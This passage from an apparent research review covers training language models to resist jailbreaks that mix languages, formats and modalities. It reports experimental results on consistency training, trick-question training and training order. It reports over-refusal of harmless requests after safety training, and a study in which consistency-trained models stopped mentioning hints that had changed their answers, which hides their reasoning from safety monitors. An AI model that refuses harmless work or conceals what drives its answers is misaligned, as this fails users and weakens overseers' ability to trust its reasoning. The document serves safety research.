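Training the model to give the same reply to plain and altered versions of a request removed most of the harmful compliance, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The training data is a likely cause. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and fulfilled in altered form, so every reply it learned to reproduce was a refusal. They expect that adding harmless requests that look suspicious would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. The harmless test sets were small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

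The method could suit mixed inputs because nobody has to write a suitable reply for each mixture. But the model must already handle the plain version well, or training will make it consistently unsafe. For a joint-meaning mixture, the plain version would have to be a written description of the whole situation, as it is for the composition gap. The altered versions should include actual mixtures, because in Mason and colleagues' image experiments, training for consistency across single changes did little for combinations of changes.

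Consistency training can also hide what influences a model's answers. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, in which hints about a user's preferred answer influence the model. Models trained to give the same reply with or without a hint mentioned hints less often, even when the hints had changed their answers. Similarly, a model might learn not to mention a request's unusual form even when the form affected its decision, which would make its written reasoning less useful to safety monitors.

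Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. If p is its rate on the altered input and p₀ its rate on the plain one, each reply earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, a reply with the behaviour earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and a reply without it earns +0.14. The reward is zero once the rates match, and it doesn't depend on how the model explains itself.

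On kinds of hint that weren't in the training data, this method reduced sycophancy about as much as training for the same reply did in one model, and more in the other. It also largely preserved the models' mentions of the hints. It needed as few as 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for same-reply training, but the model had to write 256 replies to each question. Imran and colleagues didn't test the method on refusals, but a developer could use it to match refusal rates, raising the rate on harmful mixed inputs and lowering it on harmless ones.

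### Training on meaning instead of form

Training on questions unrelated to safety may also teach models to look past the surface of a request. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 72,000 trick questions ("cunning data") from a Chinese online forum. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, even over such a short distance, because the car has to be there.

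The training used two copies of each model. A frozen teacher received the question with notes explaining the trap, while the student received only the question. The student wrote an answer and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Wang and colleagues then gave some models ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, none of which were jailbreaks. The table shows the share of unsafe or controversial replies to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

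| Model | No added training | Trick questions | Safety training | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

Across three safety tests and three models, starting with trick questions lowered the rate after safety training in all nine cases, by an average of 12 percentage points. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.8 to 2 points. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger safety method, the average improvement shrank to 2.4 points and two of the nine cases got worse.

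In their written reasoning, models trained on trick questions were hardly better at working out what a disguised request meant, but they were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before starting to plan an answer. The benefit therefore seems to come more from acting on the harm than from recognizing it. Some doubt remains about how much of the benefit came from the general skill, because each training run was done only once and about 1% of the trick questions concerned safety.

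Wang and colleagues also derive a condition for transfer. In a simplified model, they separate an input's meaning from its surface, and limit how far a change of surface can move the model's representation:

average shift ≤ ρ[(cos α / κ)√(E/μ) + L sin α]

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between it and the kinds of surface change that occurred in training. E is the remaining training error, κ measures how strongly the training data varied along its least varied direction, μ measures how much the meanings varied, and L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes outside training. When α is zero, the new change lies entirely within the directions covered in training, so a small training error keeps the shift small. When α is 90 degrees, only the term with L remains, and training on trick questions does not limit that term.

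Typed trick questions vary in wording and logic but can't vary in modality. By this condition, they offer no guarantee for a request split between speech and an image, although they might still help in practice. Training data for mixed inputs should therefore vary in the same ways as the inputs people will send. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the angle for any real input, so the condition can guide the choice of data but can't predict a failure rate.

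### Thinly covered examples and training order

Even a balanced dataset will contain few examples of some combinations. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested whether the order of training can compensate, using versions of three models from which other developers had removed refusal. They scored how easy each preference example was for the model:

m = similarity(model's reply, safe reply) − similarity(model's reply, unsafe reply)

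A high score means the model's answer is already close to the safe reply. Kumar and colleagues sorted the examples from easy to hard and split them into three stages. Within each stage, they added harder examples gradually. At the start of each new stage, they froze a copy of the latest model to use as the reference.

Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. In these categories, the rate of harmful responses was 29.7% after standard preference optimization and 7.5% after the ordered version. In well-covered categories, the rates were 16.5% and 4.4%. The ordered version lowered the rate by more percentage points in the thinly covered categories, but by about three quarters in both groups. Ordering therefore seems to have strengthened refusal generally, with no special benefit for rare categories. Refusals of harmless prompts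 stayed near zero.

The earlier arithmetic on refusal margins suggests that a general improvement would still help with inputs that mix forms. However, Kumar and colleagues tested rare subjects, and a model may recognize a rare subject in plain prose more easily than a common subject in an unusual form.

Pure inputs don't have to come before mixtures in training. One curriculum that Gupta and colleagues describe, for improving performance in several languages, begins with mixed text and ends with single languages. Scoring each example with the model, as Kumar and colleagues did, would avoid guessing which mixtures are hard.

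### Including harmless mixed inputs

If every mixed request in the training data is harmful, the model learns to refuse anything mixed. Suppose the data contains 1,000 harmful requests in two languages and 1,000 harmless requests in plain English. Refusing only the mixed requests gives the right response to all 2,000. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless requests in two languages, that rule is right only two thirds of the time, so the model has to learn something about the content.

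Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain over-refusal in much the same way. Harmful training requests contain harmless cues as well as harmful ones, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. A switch of language, a table or an attached image could become one of the harmless cues that trigger refusal.

Evidence on over-refusal of mixed inputs is limited. In Ceccatelli and colleagues' speech tests, mixing languages raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly. Refusals rose much more when Neuwinger and colleagues placed harmless requests inside text normally used for jailbreaks. The table gives the share of harmless requests refused. The set with jailbreak text was smaller, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

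| Model | Without a wrapper | Inside a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 5.3% |

Five of these six models seem to have refused more often because of the wrapper itself. Apertus-8B refused fewer harmless requests inside a wrapper, but it also fulfilled 31.8% of the wrapped harmful ones, so the wrapper made it less likely to refuse in general.

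Each harmless example should resemble a harmful one as closely as possible. Neuwinger and colleagues built both kinds from the same sentence patterns, so only the key phrases differed. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and harmless answers, then applied preference optimization to those models' own replies. The table covers harmful and harmless requests in up to 60 languages.

| Model | Stage | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
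|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| | Preference optimization | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| | Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| | Preference optimization | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| | Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| | Preference optimization | 1.4% | 6.3% |

Over-refusal rose in all three models after fine-tuning, even with harmless examples in the training data. Preference optimization reversed most of the rise in Llama but less than half of it in Olmo. Safety improved nearly as much in languages left out of the training data as in those included. However, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5% after training. Each input used only one language, so the experiment supports including matched harmless examples in general but doesn't show how many a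 mixed dataset needs.

### A test with held-out combinations

A developer could check most of these inferences by training three copies of one model on the same pure inputs. The first copy would get no mixed inputs, the second would get only harmful ones, and the third would get equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Extra pure examples would keep the total amount of training the same. The 20 combinations in the earlier table could supply the mixed inputs.

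The test should use combinations that are absent from safety training, for both harmful and harmless requests. The other 220 combinations contain only familiar pairs of settings, so they test whether the model can handle new arrangements of those pairs. A harder test would leave out a pair, such as Korean with tables. Removing the training combination that contains this pair also removes the only examples of Korean with an image and of tables with an image, so the developer would need two extra combinations to restore them. The test requests should also be new. Neuwinger and colleagues kept every version of a test request out of their training data so that a model could not pass by remembering the English original.

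Testers also need pure baselines for every harmful request to calculate the composition gap. Twelve versions would be enough: typed English prose, the other four languages, the other three formats, the two deeper levels of nesting, an image of writing, and speech. If the compliance rates were 5% on the worst relevant baseline and 10% on the mixture, the earlier simple calculation would give the 5-point gap a margin of error of about 7 points with 100 requests per version, and just under 4 with 400. Testers would therefore need to pool combinations for an overall result, or use many more requests to compare individual combinations.

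Testers should score comprehension on its own. They can ask a separate, harmless question about what each input contains, as Pan and colleagues did, and record off-topic replies separately from refusals. They can also test harmless requests in the same mixtures, as Ceccatelli and colleagues did for speech. A model that carries out most of these requests can clearly work with the form, so its refusals of the harmful versions are unlikely to come from confusion.

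If the copy trained only on pure inputs does as well as the balanced copy, the developer can leave out mixed data. If the balanced copy does better than the pure-input copy on familiar pairs but not on Korean tables, the training data must include each pair that matters. If the copy trained on harmful mixtures refuses harmless mixtures far more often than the balanced copy does, it has learned to treat mixing as a sign of harm.
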